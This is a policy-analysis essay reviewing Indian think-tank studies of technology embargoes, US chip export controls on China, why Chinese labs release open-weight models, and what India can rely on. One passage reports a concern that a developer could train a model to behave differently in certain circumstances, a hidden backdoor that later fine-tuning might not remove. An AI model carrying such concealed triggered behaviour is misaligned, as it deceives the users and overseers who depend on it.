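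The space case shows a flaw in the design of the tables. Goswami's appendix puts the missile regime in the Iron Gate cell, where nearly all the suppliers cooperate, yet he also lists India as having many alternative partners. These ratings nearly contradict each other, because the more suppliers join an embargo, the fewer remain for the target to turn to. The two tables therefore partly measure the same thing. In the 1990s, one of India's partners changed sides. India had arranged in 1993 to buy cryogenic rocket engines and the technology behind them from Russia. As Gallagher and colleagues recount, the United States threatened sanctions, and Russia dropped the technology transfer and joined the missile regime in return for American launch contracts and a part in the International Space Station.

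Supercomputing is the weakest of the three cases as evidence of self-reliance. The appendix begins with the American sanctions that followed India's 1998 nuclear tests, and says India then had few supercomputing strengths of its own. But India had unveiled its first home-built supercomputer, PARAM 8000, in 1991. Goswami's main evidence of recovery is the National Supercomputing Mission, which is hard to credit to the sanctions because the government launched it 17 years later, in 2015. The mission has installed 37 machines with a combined speed of about 40 petaflops (40 million billion calculations a second) and roughly half Indian content. AIRAWAT, the best known of India's recent machines, ranked 75th in the world in June 2023. Frontier, the American machine at the top of that list, was about 30 times as fast as all 37 together. Goswami admits that India has a long way to go.

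### The flowcharts

Goswami turned the matrices into two flowcharts for officials. A government considering an embargo would start by asking whether the technology is critical. If it is, and the suppliers are scattered, the government would build a coalition until it covered enough of world production, for which Goswami uses 70 per cent. It would then fit the embargo to the target:

- Against a country with strong research, it would limit the embargo to five to seven years and offer incentives to cooperate.
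- Against a country with middling research, it would withhold only the most critical components.
- Against a country with weak research, it would withhold everything.

Officials would then watch the target's patents, research spending and foreign collaborations for signs of a breakthrough. They would review the embargo every quarter and every year. They would attempt a comprehensive embargo only if the benefits were more than twice the costs.

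A targeted government would first identify the technologies it could not easily replace. Where it was dependent but had strong research, it would put about 60 per cent of its money into domestic development and 40 per cent into other suppliers if it expected to break even in 8 to 12 years. If not, it would accept dependence and negotiate for access. A country with weak research would share the cost with others in the same position.

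Goswami says that these numbers are illustrative and that governments should derive their own from data, but he then claims that historical cases match them. He writes that ISRO roughly followed the 60/40 split, without giving a figure from its budget, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group passed the 70 per cent mark, without showing a calculation. He also writes that ISRO's success confirms the flowchart's "predictive power", but that success was decades old when he drew the chart and is one of the cases he based it on, so it cannot count as a prediction.

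The advice to set time limits and hold regular reviews is sensible even without the numbers. It would also apply to tools other than export controls, such as cutting a country off from the banking system, which Goswami suspects may matter more. He cites Iran, which lost much of its oil revenue after SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, disconnected it in 2012. But the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, so the disconnection was only part of the cause.

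### American chip controls on China

Goswami classifies the American controls inconsistently. When he combines the two tables, he puts them in the Fragile Bloc (which he now calls the "Fragile Monopoly"), because the United States and its allies control chokepoints such as ASML's lithography machines but cooperate unevenly. In the chapter of predictions, he says the controls seem at first to belong in the cell of maximum effectiveness because of coordinated restrictions by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but that this strength hides severe weaknesses. De La Bruyère and Picarsic, in the Hinrich Foundation's *The need for alliances in US tech denial strategy* (2025), support the Fragile Bloc classification. They argue that the current measures make evasion more profitable, and that only coordination with allies can close the gaps.

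Goswami classifies China as a Resilient Transformer, with strong research and many alternative partners. China's research is clearly strong, and its huge home market gives its chipmakers customers that Indian rocket engineers never had. The claim about partners is less convincing. Goswami names Russia, which he says is good at designing chips but not at making them. China already has capable designers but lacks the most advanced manufacturing equipment, which Russia cannot supply. On this evidence China belongs among the Determined Innovators, which in Goswami's scheme would mean a slower and more expensive route.

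From these placements he forecasts that:

1. The controls will seriously hamper China's production of advanced chips for about three to five years.
2. By 2030 China will make chips that are inferior to the best Western ones but good enough for most civilian and military uses.
3. Within about a decade it will reach parity.
4. The world technology market will split permanently, with Russia, possibly Iran and other excluded countries gathering round China.

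Goswami expects controls on AI to do even worse. He calls them a Paper Wall because AI consists largely of software and methods. His example is LLaMA, a language model that nobody could recall once people had copied the trained parameters Meta released in 2023. This is a good argument about finished models, but training and running new ones still takes GPUs, which US controls have targeted since 2022. Restricting chips is the main way the United States tries to restrict AI, so Goswami cannot treat AI denial as separate from chip denial.

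Part of Goswami's forecast can be checked, although he does not say whether his three to five years run from 2022 or from the paper's publication. The lasting split is harder to test because he gives no measure of it, such as the share of Chinese data centres using foreign chips. He also predicts that American chip companies' lost revenue will create pressure to relax the controls. Washington had begun to relax them shortly before he published, a policy Kotasthane has analysed separately. If the companies keep persuading Washington to relax the controls, Chinese firms will go on buying American chips and the two markets will stay connected for longer, making the permanent split he predicts less likely.

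His complaint that the Americans and their allies have mostly relied on static prohibitions does not fit the record either. The United States revised its rules in 2023 and 2024 and reversed itself on sales of the H20 chip within a few months in 2025, though it may have handled these changes badly.

### What counts as working

Goswami rightly says early in the paper that one can judge an embargo only against the aims of the country imposing it. Some governments want to keep a technology from a rival permanently, while others want to delay the rival or push it to negotiate. But he does not establish the aim in each case, and he often treats the target's eventual success as proof that the embargo failed.

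Goswami puts China's mineral embargoes in the Fragile Bloc because China dominates production but acts alone. After China restricted rare earths in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and developed recycling and substitutes, which reduced its dependence within five years. Goswami concludes that such embargoes are eventually easy to get around. Yet Teer credits China's mineral cuts in the 2025 dispute with forcing Washington to bargain over its chip controls. If Teer is right, an embargo can win concessions in the short term even if the target could eventually get around it.

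Goswami gives no rule for choosing his cases. Each of the eight cells has one example, and three of the examples are from India. Three of the four appendix studies are also mainly about India, a large country with good scientists and a strong reason to persist. A fairer sample would include countries that gave up, which attract less attention because nothing came of their programmes. Gallagher and colleagues note that most of the non-nuclear states that joined the missile regime agreed to eliminate their offensive missiles as a condition of entry. They did so partly for the incentives of membership and partly to avoid remaining subject to export restrictions.

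He also sets no threshold for "high" control or "low" cooperation, and he assigned the cases to cells already knowing how they ended. It would have been a better test to have two people score each embargo separately, using only documents from its start, and then compare their scores with what happened.

Some of Goswami's placements are open to dispute. He treats Iraq in the 1980s, an Iron Gate against a Vulnerable Dependent, as a complete success for denial. But Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and American companies complained that European ones had sold it dangerous equipment. Goswami acknowledges that military force played a part, so the case cannot show what export controls achieve by themselves. Gallagher and colleagues cite the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, who found that Chinese and North Korean help brought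 Pakistan's missile tests forward by a few years. He also judged that Pakistan could eventually have built the missiles without any foreign supplier, which suggests that its research was not weak.

### The Soviet machine tools

Goswami opens a companion post for the Takshashila Institution with a Cold War example. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union nine milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could carve submarine propellers so precisely that Soviet submarines became 20 times quieter, and the distance at which American crews could detect them fell from 100 miles to about five. Goswami writes that the Pentagon put the cost of making up for this at $30 billion.

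The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) supports Goswami's view that CoCom was weak, describing it as a voluntary "gentlemen's agreement" with about a dozen permanent staff and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000. Decisions had to be unanimous, and members could still depart from them. Goswami adds that France sold the Soviets ten similar machines and faced few consequences.

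The sale is better evidence that technology denial had been working than of the "paradox of technology denial" Goswami uses it to illustrate. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Soviets needed special machines that no CoCom member could legally sell them. If they could easily have made the machines or bought them elsewhere, the sale would have done the West very little harm. A higher estimate of the damage therefore implies that the embargo had been more valuable until then. This suggests that a country imposing an embargo should guard a few critical machines more carefully, as Goswami recommends.

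Estimates of the alleged damage vary enormously. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion and warns that the true cost is difficult to determine. In October 1987 the Pentagon spoke of "at least $1 billion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* also lists eight machines rather than nine: four that Toshiba sold in April 1981 for $17.4 million, and four simpler ones from April 1983 for $10.7 million. With the Pentagon's figure and the full price of all eight machines, the ratio of damage to sale price falls from nearly 2,000 to about 36.

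Some in the U.S. government also had a motive to exaggerate the damage. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article for the CIA's in-house journal, an analyst who had worked on the affair recalled that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for much more spending on submarines. Toshiba had reason to play the damage down, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported its claim that the Soviets already had French submarine equipment. If the French machines arrived first and did the same job, the Japanese ones made less difference.

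Gallagher and colleagues cite Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, which found that Western analysts had overstated both Soviet trouble with machining ball bearings and the help the Soviets got from Western technology. The same warning applies to propellers. The Soviet navy might have solved the problem itself a few years later, in which case the West lost only those few years of advantage through the leak.

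### Delay and self-reliance

Gallagher and colleagues reviewed American efforts to control dangerous technology since 1945 and found that attempts to deny countries the means to make weapons of mass destruction "slowed but rarely stopped" the determined ones. They cite Mistry's estimate that developing key missile components at home took India five years longer than buying them abroad would have, and cost 10 per cent more. The delay is considerable, but the added cost is much less than the heavy costs Goswami describes for the closely related space programme.

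The claim that denial speeds up self-reliance can mean that an embargo leads a country to make more of a technology itself, or that the country gets the technology sooner. Goswami's Indian cases support the first meaning, but Mistry's figures count against the second, since India got its missiles later than it would have with foreign parts. The same embargo can increase domestic production and cause delays, so China could end up with a more independent chip industry and still spend years with worse chips than it could have bought.

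Gallagher and colleagues report embargoes that backfired. In 1946 the United States cut off even Britain from nuclear secrets, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. China invested heavily in satellites after the Reagan administration refused to help it make them. Goswami's boldest example is the American embargo of 1950, which he says pushed China toward the Soviet Union. The Soviets supplied 156 industrial projects, and China had nuclear weapons by 1964 and a satellite in orbit by 1970. But the embargo did not create the alliance, though it may have deepened China's dependence on Soviet help. Beijing and Moscow had signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950, months before China entered the Korean War and the United States responded with the embargo.

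Goswami is more measured in the post than in the paper. In the post, he grants that the nuclear regime has been "genuinely effective at slowing proliferation for decades" and that the chip controls hurt China in the short term. So his disagreement with Gallagher and colleagues is mostly about the value of a delay. They argue that this depends on how the imposing country uses the extra time, and they also count that country's losses. American goods exports fell from 8.2 per cent of national output in 1980 to 5.2 per cent in 1986, which they attribute to the Reagan administration's tight controls, although a very strong dollar must have caused much of the fall.

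Gallagher and colleagues also rated five emerging technologies on a two-by-two chart, by whether controls would be feasible and desirable. Only controls on hypersonic weapons were rated as both, and only if the aim was to stop the weapons spreading to more countries. They called the positions subjective, explained that one cell was empty because of how they had picked the technologies, and invited other analysts to move the points. Goswami's tables would be more useful with the same warnings. The tables give officials good questions to ask before imposing an embargo or responding to one, but they cannot be used to predict how many years it will last.

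## Causal reasoning on chip sales to China and Chinese open models

Goswami compared whole embargoes, while Kotasthane traced the effects of one, the American limits on AI chips for China, step by step to India. In an April issue brief, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, Kotasthane (2026) concluded that restricting the chips no longer makes strategic sense. He also thinks India gains from a strong Chinese AI industry, because Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to download. Much of the brief's advice depends on why the labs do this and when they might stop, which he, Pai and Bharath Reddy examined in a longer paper in August.

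### From chips to AI

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell advanced chips to China, while Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wants to withhold them. The argument for withholding them is that without advanced chips and the machines that make them, China lacks compute, and without compute it lacks AI capability. Kotasthane accepts the first step. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines and, by his account, is stuck at a 7-nanometre process while TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. But he does not think a lack of compute leaves China without AI capability.

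His explanation uses Huang's picture of AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. A country that is weak in one layer can compensate in the others. Some Chinese firms used abundant electricity to run large numbers of less efficient chips, and had many engineers to get more out of those chips. They also improved their models. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

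Kotasthane cites DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, as evidence that the link has broken, and calls both competitive frontier labs. He adds that Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, its second-highest ever, and spent a record 192.3 billion yuan (22 per cent of revenue) on research.

The Huawei figures are weak evidence about AI because the company also sells phones and network equipment, and because research spending measures effort rather than results. DeepSeek is better evidence, but it does not show what a lab can do without American chips, because it trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on 512 of Nvidia's H800s, a slower chip that the US did not restrict until October 2023. DeepSeek therefore succeeded partly because of loose export rules, as well as clever engineering.

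Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, raises the same difficulty. After the company announced it in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand. If he is right, Kimi K3 shows that chips are getting past the controls, which could be a reason to tighten them.

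Kotasthane also claims more in his summary than in the body of the brief. In the summary, he writes that the controls "failed to restrict AI capability". In the body, he writes that they partly achieved this aim and perhaps gained the United States two to three years in leading-edge manufacturing, and that some Chinese firms are probably short of compute. His evidence supports the milder version, in which the link has weakened but still holds to some degree.

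### The causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram shows variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things being equal, the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing, which means it amplifies a change, as when unpaid interest adds to a debt and so increases the next interest charge. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it dampens a change, as a thermostat does.

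Kotasthane's diagram has eight variables:

1. US chip exports to China
2. China's development on the US technology stack, meaning American chips and software
3. The US chip industry's revenue and research capacity
4. The intensity of China's efforts to substitute its own hardware
5. China's AI output on its own hardware
6. Open-source models that India can use
7. CUDA lock-in
8. India's dependency on a single AI provider

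One reinforcing loop, which Kotasthane calls the ecosystem flywheel, follows Huang's argument. More chip exports lead to more Chinese development on the US stack. This gives the American chip industry more revenue and research capacity, which leads to more exports.

The other loop starts when Washington cuts exports. Chinese development on the US stack falls with them (+), so China tries harder to replace American hardware (−). Greater effort produces more AI output on Chinese hardware (+), which leads to still more effort (+). Only these last two arrows form the loop, which Kotasthane calls indigenous acceleration and says sustains itself once triggered. Another arrow connects it to the flywheel, because AI output on Chinese hardware reduces American chip companies' revenue (−). He and Manchi had argued in their book *When the Chips Are Down* that keeping an adversary dependent on one's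 products is an underrated strategy, and the diagram shows what he thinks the United States lost by giving it up.

Open-source models reduce India's dependency on a single provider (−), while CUDA lock-in increases it (+). Chinese development on either American hardware (+) or Chinese hardware (+) adds to the supply of models, since a model can run on different chips from those used to train it. Kotasthane's main conclusion is that India gets open models whatever the US government decides about chips. In his view, a ban would instead damage Nvidia, making it a weaker supplier with less commercial reason to offer India reliable terms.

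### India's three interventions

A second version of the diagram adds three things India can do. It can develop its own models, as the Bengaluru company Sarvam has begun to do, which increases the supply (+). It can negotiate guaranteed access to compute through Pax Silica, which reduces dependency directly (−). It can also pay for software that makes GPUs interchangeable, which reduces CUDA lock-in (−).

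The software proposal is the most original of the three. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes it as a series of mathematical operations. On an Nvidia chip, the framework runs these operations using CUDA libraries that engineers have tuned for that hardware over many years. Kotasthane wants India to fund open-source middleware that would sit between the framework and the chip and translate the operations into efficient code for whichever chip is available. A data centre could then change suppliers without rewriting its programs. He names three existing projects that do parts of this: Apache's TVM, MLIR and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime.

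Kotasthane argues that this would cost little compared with subsidies for chip factories and would make India less dependent on one company's plans and one government's export policy. He does not estimate the cost or say what Indian money would add to projects that already have large backers. The main alternatives to Nvidia's chips, from AMD, Google and Intel, are also American, and he rules out Huawei's on security grounds. So until India has competitive AI chips of its own, middleware would free it from Nvidia but leave it dependent on the US government. Middleware is still worth having, because Indian chip start-ups will struggle to find customers if existing software doesn't run easily on their products.

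Kotasthane was right to warn in April that Pax Silica membership did not guarantee access. In June Washington ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for all users worldwide, including those in India. According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, India's information-technology secretary, S. Krishnan, said American officials had since assured him that they would not cut off technology once they had provided it. He added that India would have to see how this worked in practice. One of the models came back on 1 July, but Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* reported that Washington kept its restrictions on the more powerful one.

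### Signs without sizes

The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size or how long it takes. This matters most for the claim that Chinese substitution sustains itself. Suppose that each extra unit of effort produces *a* units of AI output on Chinese hardware, and each unit of output prompts *b* units of further effort. A push of one unit then grows to

1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …

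If *ab* is 0.5, the total levels off at 2. The total keeps growing without another push only if *ab* is at least 1. The two plus signs mean that *a* and *b* are positive, which is not enough to show that the loop sustains itself. Delays also matter, because new chip factories take years to build and an American official might be satisfied with whatever advantage the United States gained in the meantime.

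The conclusion about India's supply of models has the same weakness. In the diagram, cutting exports reduces the number of models that Chinese labs build on American hardware and increases the number they build on Chinese hardware. The total could rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger, so the arrows alone do not show that India would do equally well whether or not exports are cut.

Kotasthane also describes US chip exports as exogenous, meaning that their level is set from outside the system, here by American policy. But the arrow that completes the flywheel runs from the chip industry's revenue back to exports, which makes exports depend on something inside the system. He could fix this inconsistency by separating Washington's permission to sell from the quantity Nvidia sells.

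That change would also let the diagram include Beijing's influence over sales. In August 2025, weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the chip, and Nvidia asked its suppliers to suspend production. In February 2026 it was still unclear whether China would admit the few H200s that Washington had licensed. The brief recounts all this, but the diagram omits it. Beijing's willingness to turn away American chips shows that it is already committed to replacing them. China's heavy state investment in semiconductors began in 2014, eight years before the controls, so lifting the controls might do little to weaken that commitment.

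The diagram also omits an effect that directly concerns India. If Chinese developers build on American chips, they write more code for CUDA, which makes CUDA harder to displace. The diagram should therefore have an arrow with a plus sign from Chinese development on the US stack to CUDA lock-in. This means that selling chips to China would increase the dependence that Kotasthane wants India to reduce. He is also inconsistent about competition. He says that a supplier without competitors has less incentive to treat India well, but he expects competition from Chinese hardware to make Nvidia less reliable.

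He disclosed that he used Anthropic's Claude to generate the loops and to look for logical inconsistencies. These ones survived the check.

### How far Chinese models trail

The brief describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as frontier labs, but the programme's own annual report says that all frontier models come from American labs. Five of Kotasthane's colleagues published that report, *State of AI Governance, 2025*, two months before the brief. The disagreement is partly about the word "frontier", which can mean the best models or a group close behind them.

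The 2026 estimates of the gap are fairly close. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts it at roughly six months. It also quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as saying that Chinese companies are six to nine months behind, with models 90 to 95 per cent as capable, and spend less than a tenth as much on training. A July opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *Let’s make China work for us, securely*, says that Chinese open-weight models trail Anthropic's by about eight months. Chinmayi Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* for the law and security site Lawfare, reported that independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had gone further in December 2025, judging that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even passed their global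 counterparts.

These figures are rough. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding tests, so the lag depends on the task. Outsiders can also compare only the models they can test, which excludes any that labs keep internal.

The gap in compute is much wider. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders say their country is about two years behind the United States in compute. If both sets of figures are right, Chinese labs are two years behind in compute but only six to nine months behind in capability, which strongly supports Kotasthane's view that the other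 layers adapted.

But some of the adaptation depends on distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study in which the way Moonshot's Kimi K2 used tools was closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Claude models were to each other. Distillation can keep a lab close behind the leader, but it is less useful for getting ahead. If American companies guarded their models better, Chinese labs would fall further behind to the extent that they rely on distillation.

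### The case for controls

A defender of the controls can grant that China will eventually make good AI chips and still want to limit how much compute it has before then. In *Why Selling Nvidia H200s to China Would be a Colossal Strategic Blunder* (2026), the consultant Daniel Wagner also disputes Kotasthane's view that access to American chips weakens China's drive to replace them. He thinks access speeds up the replacement, because engineers who run H200s at scale learn how advanced memory, power management and software work together. He adds that China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology would put any such chips within reach of its army and intelligence services.

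Wagner gives no evidence of how much engineers learn this way, and Chinese firms had years of experience with Nvidia chips before the controls. His point about military use is harder to answer from the brief, because none of the eight variables represents military use, which is a main reason for Washington's policy.

Other critics focus on enforcement. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the January 2026 rule on H200 sales "strategically incoherent and unenforceable". The rule requires exporters to explain how they will vet customers and secure the chips, and to list customers in countries of concern who will use them remotely. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that once the chips are in China, only Chinese companies can enforce these promises, and the US Commerce Department has almost no leverage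 over those companies.

On 16 November 2026, Washington issued an interim rule targeting computing facilities outside China that serve Chinese firms. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said the rule exposed a key route by which Chinese labs get advanced compute. He said Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia faced curbs because they had acted as transshipment networks. If the route was as important as he says, the results of export controls so far understate what they could do if well enforced.

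Kotasthane makes one concession to this side, that restricting the most advanced lithography machines "might still make limited strategic sense". These machines are easier to control than chips because only ASML makes them and they are too large to smuggle in a suitcase. But the concession is hard to reconcile with his opposition to chip controls. Without the machines, China struggles to make enough good chips and needs more imports, so selling it H200s would relieve the shortage that the lithography controls create. Kotasthane could answer that imports would also take orders away from Chinese chipmakers and slow their progress. The outcome would depend on which effect was stronger.

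The two sides also judge success differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the United States has still not settled what the controls should achieve or how to measure their success. The controls have failed if the aim is to keep China from building capable AI, but they may be working if it is to hold China some months behind and short of compute. Kotasthane's evidence does not show otherwise.

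### Why Chinese labs give their models away

The brief treats Chinese open models as a dependable supply for India. The August paper examines that assumption. Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations for the supply, several of which may hold at once:

1. Training is cheap. DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for R1. Distillation and efficient designs save money, and labs can build on each other's published models.
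2. Open models bring prestige. R1's success wiped about $1 trillion off the value of technology stocks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a 29-country body for AI cooperation, known as WAICO.
3. Free models undercut American labs, which need to charge for theirs. They only have to be good enough for most customers.
4. China can absorb the cost. Capital controls keep household savings in state banks, which gives the government cheap money to invest. Hundreds of subsidised firms then compete until prices collapse.
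5. Free models create demand for other Chinese products. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and charges for the cloud computing on which many developers run them.

The evidence for cheap training is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek's $294,000 covers only the final stage, in which it taught an existing model to reason, and the underlying model cost millions of dollars more. The paper puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around 200 million, presumably in dollars. That is nearly 700 times DeepSeek's figure, so who pays matters much more. Alibaba can draw on its cloud business, where revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, but smaller labs without a cloud business have no comparable way to pay for training.

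Kotasthane and colleagues reject a sixth explanation, that the labs publish their models because they lack the compute to serve customers themselves. They cite reports of idle capacity in Chinese data centres. They also point out that Alibaba, which has the most GPUs in China, publishes the most models, and that Meta published its models though it faced no export controls.

This dismissal is too quick. Scientific American reported that three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A week later it published the weights, so that other companies could run the model. Cheung and Wang also see China's support for open models as a deliberate response to its shortage of compute. The paper itself mentions that Chinese cloud providers have faced pressure to raise their prices, which suggests scarcity more than excess.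 A shortage of compute may well explain Moonshot's behaviour, though it cannot explain Alibaba's.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect open release to last even if one reason for it weakens, because it has several. That would follow if the reasons were independent, but a single decision in Beijing could override most of them. Companies can also change their minds. In April 2026 Alibaba released its third proprietary model, which the Taipei Times (2026) took as a possible sign of retreat from open release.

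### When the supply might shrink

The August paper has its own causal loop diagram, and it improves on the one in April because it includes forces that could end the trend. Four reinforcing loops favour openness:

- Labs save money by building on each other's models.
- Free models reduce the price of closed ones, which pushes more labs to publish.
- Free models bring in cloud revenue, which pays for new models.
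- Chinese factories that use the models generate data for improving them.

Two balancing loops work against it. First, competition drives out weaker labs, and the survivors have less need to give their models away. Second, the more the world relies on Chinese models, the more Beijing could gain from restricting them.

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that restriction becomes rational for Beijing only after China crosses three thresholds, roughly in this order.

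| Threshold | What would have to happen | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic consolidation | Hundreds of labs shrink to between five and eight large firms, which Beijing can coordinate | Under way |
| Ecosystem lock-in | Foreign customers rely so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving is expensive | Early stage; 12 to 18 more months needed |
| Commoditisation saturation | American labs lose most of their pricing power, and labs elsewhere keep publishing good open models | Not reached |

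Even then, the effect of a restriction would depend on how long labs outside China need to fill the gap, which the paper calls the compensation delay. If it were a few months, China would lose customers and gain no leverage. If it were 12 to 18 months, China could use access to its models as a bargaining tool, especially with developing countries. The paper predicts gradual restrictions from late 2028. Chinese labs might publish their best models six months late, hold back some capabilities, or need a licence for models above a certain size. WAICO members might get better terms.

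The paper also undermines the April conclusion that India gets open models whatever Washington does. On its account, American controls force Chinese labs to use costlier domestic hardware, which drives out the weaker labs and hastens the consolidation that makes it practical for Beijing to restrict exports. Chip policy would therefore affect India's supply of models, but after a delay that the April diagram could not show.

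### Beijing's export order

Beijing moved sooner than the authors expected. On 16 October 2026, ten weeks after the paper came out, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. ChinaTalk says that exporters would need a licence for a model's weights and core code if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some public measure. Four recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the size threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the size and ranking thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", a broad category in Chinese security law.

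For now the draft largely preserves openness. It exempts models already in the public domain and services that foreigners use through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Open-source exports would get automatic licences, and a commerce ministry spokesperson said they could proceed once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that two labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

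Kotasthane and colleagues therefore got the form of the restriction largely right, since one of their four possibilities was a licence for models above a size or capability threshold. Their timing is harder to judge, because Beijing proposed the legal power two years earlier than they predicted but has not yet used it to hold back an open model. The proposal came only weeks after the paper judged that China had not yet crossed any of the three thresholds. Those thresholds may be a better guide to when Beijing will use the power than to when it would propose it.

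They had also reasoned that China never restricted solar panel exports, because it profits from their spread, and that the same logic applies to AI models. The October draft includes 12 solar technologies, including methods for making advanced panels. The ministry is restricting the know-how while Chinese firms keep selling the panels. It treats AI in much the same way, restricting model weights while firms keep selling online services.

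Goswami's advice is the title of his November post for the Takshashila Institution, *China's AI export curbs: ignore the list, watch the registration requirement*. Exporters have had to register since 16 October, although the scope of the duty remains unsettled, whereas the list was still a draft when the law firm Akin reviewed it on 20 November in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters must state on the forms who will receive a technology and what it will be used for, which gives Beijing the information it would need to restrict exports selectively later.

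Bharath Reddy reached a similar view in *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* (The Indian Express). He wrote that the order changes almost nothing today but lets China monitor, slow or stop the flow of AI exports whenever it likes. He noted that the draft leaves API access unrestricted, which keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider, but requires a licence for model weights, which would make those users independent.

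### What India can rely on

Indian firms can keep running and adapting the Chinese models they have already downloaded, whatever Beijing does. Hindustan Times published the argument that this makes a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware more sovereign than an American model behind an API, because Washington can switch off the API. The June cut-off supports that argument. But if new Chinese releases stopped, Indian users would fall further behind the frontier every month until they found another supplier.

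The dependence can also return through the services around the model. Sharma compares free Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms business, in which the supplier profits from everything the customer must buy afterwards. Indian firms can avoid this by running the weights on domestic infrastructure. Sarvam began offering such a service in November 2026, hosting DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Google's Gemma. Critics objected that a company with government support for building an Indian model was selling access to Chinese ones. Krishnan replied that hosting open models in India did not violate the IndiaAI Mission's principles (Aryan 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*).

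The programme advises keeping several suppliers. Reddy adds that they should be in several countries, and suggests that India, Europe and the Gulf states form a consortium to build open models. This would shorten the compensation delay and so reduce what Beijing could gain from a restriction. He does not say what the consortium would cost or who would pay for it, and training frontier models is expensive.

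Kotasthane would bar Chinese models from defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. He worries that a developer could train a model to behave differently in certain circumstances, and that later training by the user might not remove the behaviour. The user also cannot check what training data the developer chose. For ordinary business uses, he thinks further training deals with the main problems, such as censorship. The Hindustan Times article replies that hidden behaviour is not unique to open-weight models. That is true, but India has more reason to worry about a developer under the authority of a rival state.

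The brief does not define critical infrastructure. The term could cover banks, telecoms networks and power companies, though these are among the businesses most likely to want cheap models.

For sensitive work, Kotasthane recommends that India adapt "reliable" open-source models on infrastructure it controls. He does not say which models are reliable, but his argument implies that Chinese ones are not. According to the August paper, American open-weight models lag behind Chinese ones in coding, agentic and intelligence tests, so the most sensitive users might have to settle for weaker models. Krishnan's ministry already accepts a similar compromise. While it waits for access to Anthropic's restricted model, it tests critical government software with alternatives that he estimates are 60 to 70 per cent as capable.

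## Studies of the chip industry and India's place in it

Kotasthane's opinions on AI chips grew out of earlier work on the whole chip industry. The fullest account of that work is *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), which he wrote with Abhiram Manchi, who has also worked in the industry. It covers how countries came to specialise, why India fell behind after an early start, and what governments can do about a supply chain that none of them controls. The programme's shorter studies use this analysis to give advice on partners, tariffs and subsidies. India has since spent enough on chips that we can compare much of that advice with what happened.

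### Why countries specialised

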